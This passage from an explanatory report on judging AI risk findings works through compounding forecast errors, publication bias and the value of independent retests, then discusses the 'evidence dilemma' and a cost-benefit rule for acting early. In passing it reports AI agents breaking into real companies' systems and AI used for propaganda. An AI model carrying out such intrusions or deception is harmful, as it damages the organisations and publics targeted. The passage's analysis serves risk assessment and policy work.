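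Small errors in the four inputs compound. If all four are 0.10 too high, the chance of common use is 5%, and if all four are 0.10 too low, it is 24%. With the same errors, the chance of "possible" ranges from 53% to 86%. It makes more sense to report a range than to report 12% alone.

The scored forecasts are most relevant to the 0.80. Models have usually reached a given test score sooner than people predicted, which is a reason to raise that input. The forecasts give little reason to raise the 0.60, because a better test score may not carry over to real work. For the 0.30, adoption data for similar tools are a better guide than benchmarks. If the paper had reported a failure, the reader would also have to allow for the chance that the result would stop being true, as happened with 22 of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested.

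Publication bias, in which researchers or journals publish successes more readily than failures, mainly affects the 0.85 figure. Suppose that 20 of 100 ideas for improving AI work. A test detects a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. If one team tests each idea, there will be 16 real successes and four false ones, so 80% of published successes are real.

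Now suppose five teams test every idea, and only successes appear in print. Nearly all of the 20 working ideas will succeed at least once. The number of useless ideas that do so is

80 × (1 − 0.95^5) ≈ 18

Only about 52% of the ideas with a published success now work. Replacing 85% with 52% lowers the chance of "possible" from 68% to 42%, and the chance of "common" from 12% to 7%. A reader who could see all five results for each idea would easily spot most of the false successes, because they would show one success and four failures.

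An independent retest helps a lot if the team running it would also have published a failure. In the same example, that team would confirm 16 of the 20 working ideas but only about one of the 18 useless ones. An idea that passed would have about a 95% chance of working.

Publication bias can also make real effects look larger than they are, because lucky results are easier to publish. If it has done so here, the 0.80 should be lower as well, since later models have to improve more than the paper suggests.

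### The evidence dilemma

Governments and companies often have to decide what to do about a finding while these probabilities are still uncertain. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting on early findings may lead to needless or ineffective measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may mean acting too late to prevent the harm.

Some early findings have been poor guides to action. A company that spent its security budget in 2022 on defences against gradient attacks would have prepared for a method that criminals had little reason to use. Emergency laws against deepfakes in the 2024 elections would have addressed only a small share of political deception. Worse, a government that had funded AI for laboratories because of the 44% figure in the Toner-Rodgers paper would have relied on data that MIT later disowned. Early measures can also delay useful products and may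 be hard to repeal.

The case for acting early is strongest when harm could come quickly or be irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Agents broke into real companies' systems in the same year that the UK AI Security Institute published its results from simulated attacks. The Russia-linked website started using AI for propaganda 21 months after Goldstein's experiment, which left more time to act. Forecasters have also tended to expect new abilities later than they appeared, so a government that relies on the median forecast may have less time than it thinks.

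A simple rule is to act when

chance of harm × loss prevented > cost of the measure

If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million, it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 10%. Which probability to use depends on the kind of harm. Job losses across a profession would require AI to be in common use, so the chance in the accounting example is at most 12%, and the decision is unclear because the range of 5% to 24% includes 10%. A serious cyberattack might require only one capable system and one attacker. For a finding about hacking with the same inputs, the relevant probability would be closer to the 68% for "possible", though the attacker would still have to use the system and succeed.

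The rule leaves out the option of waiting. If a retest would take three months and the harm is at least two years away, waiting adds little risk and may save the $1 million. But if the measure takes 18 months to set up and the harm could arrive in 12, the measure could already come too late, and waiting for the retest would delay it further.

Between these extremes, a government can start with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as paying for the retest or requiring companies to report incidents. It can also prepare stronger measures and decide in advance which test result would trigger them. This makes needless action less likely, but it requires a test that can still measure the newest models.
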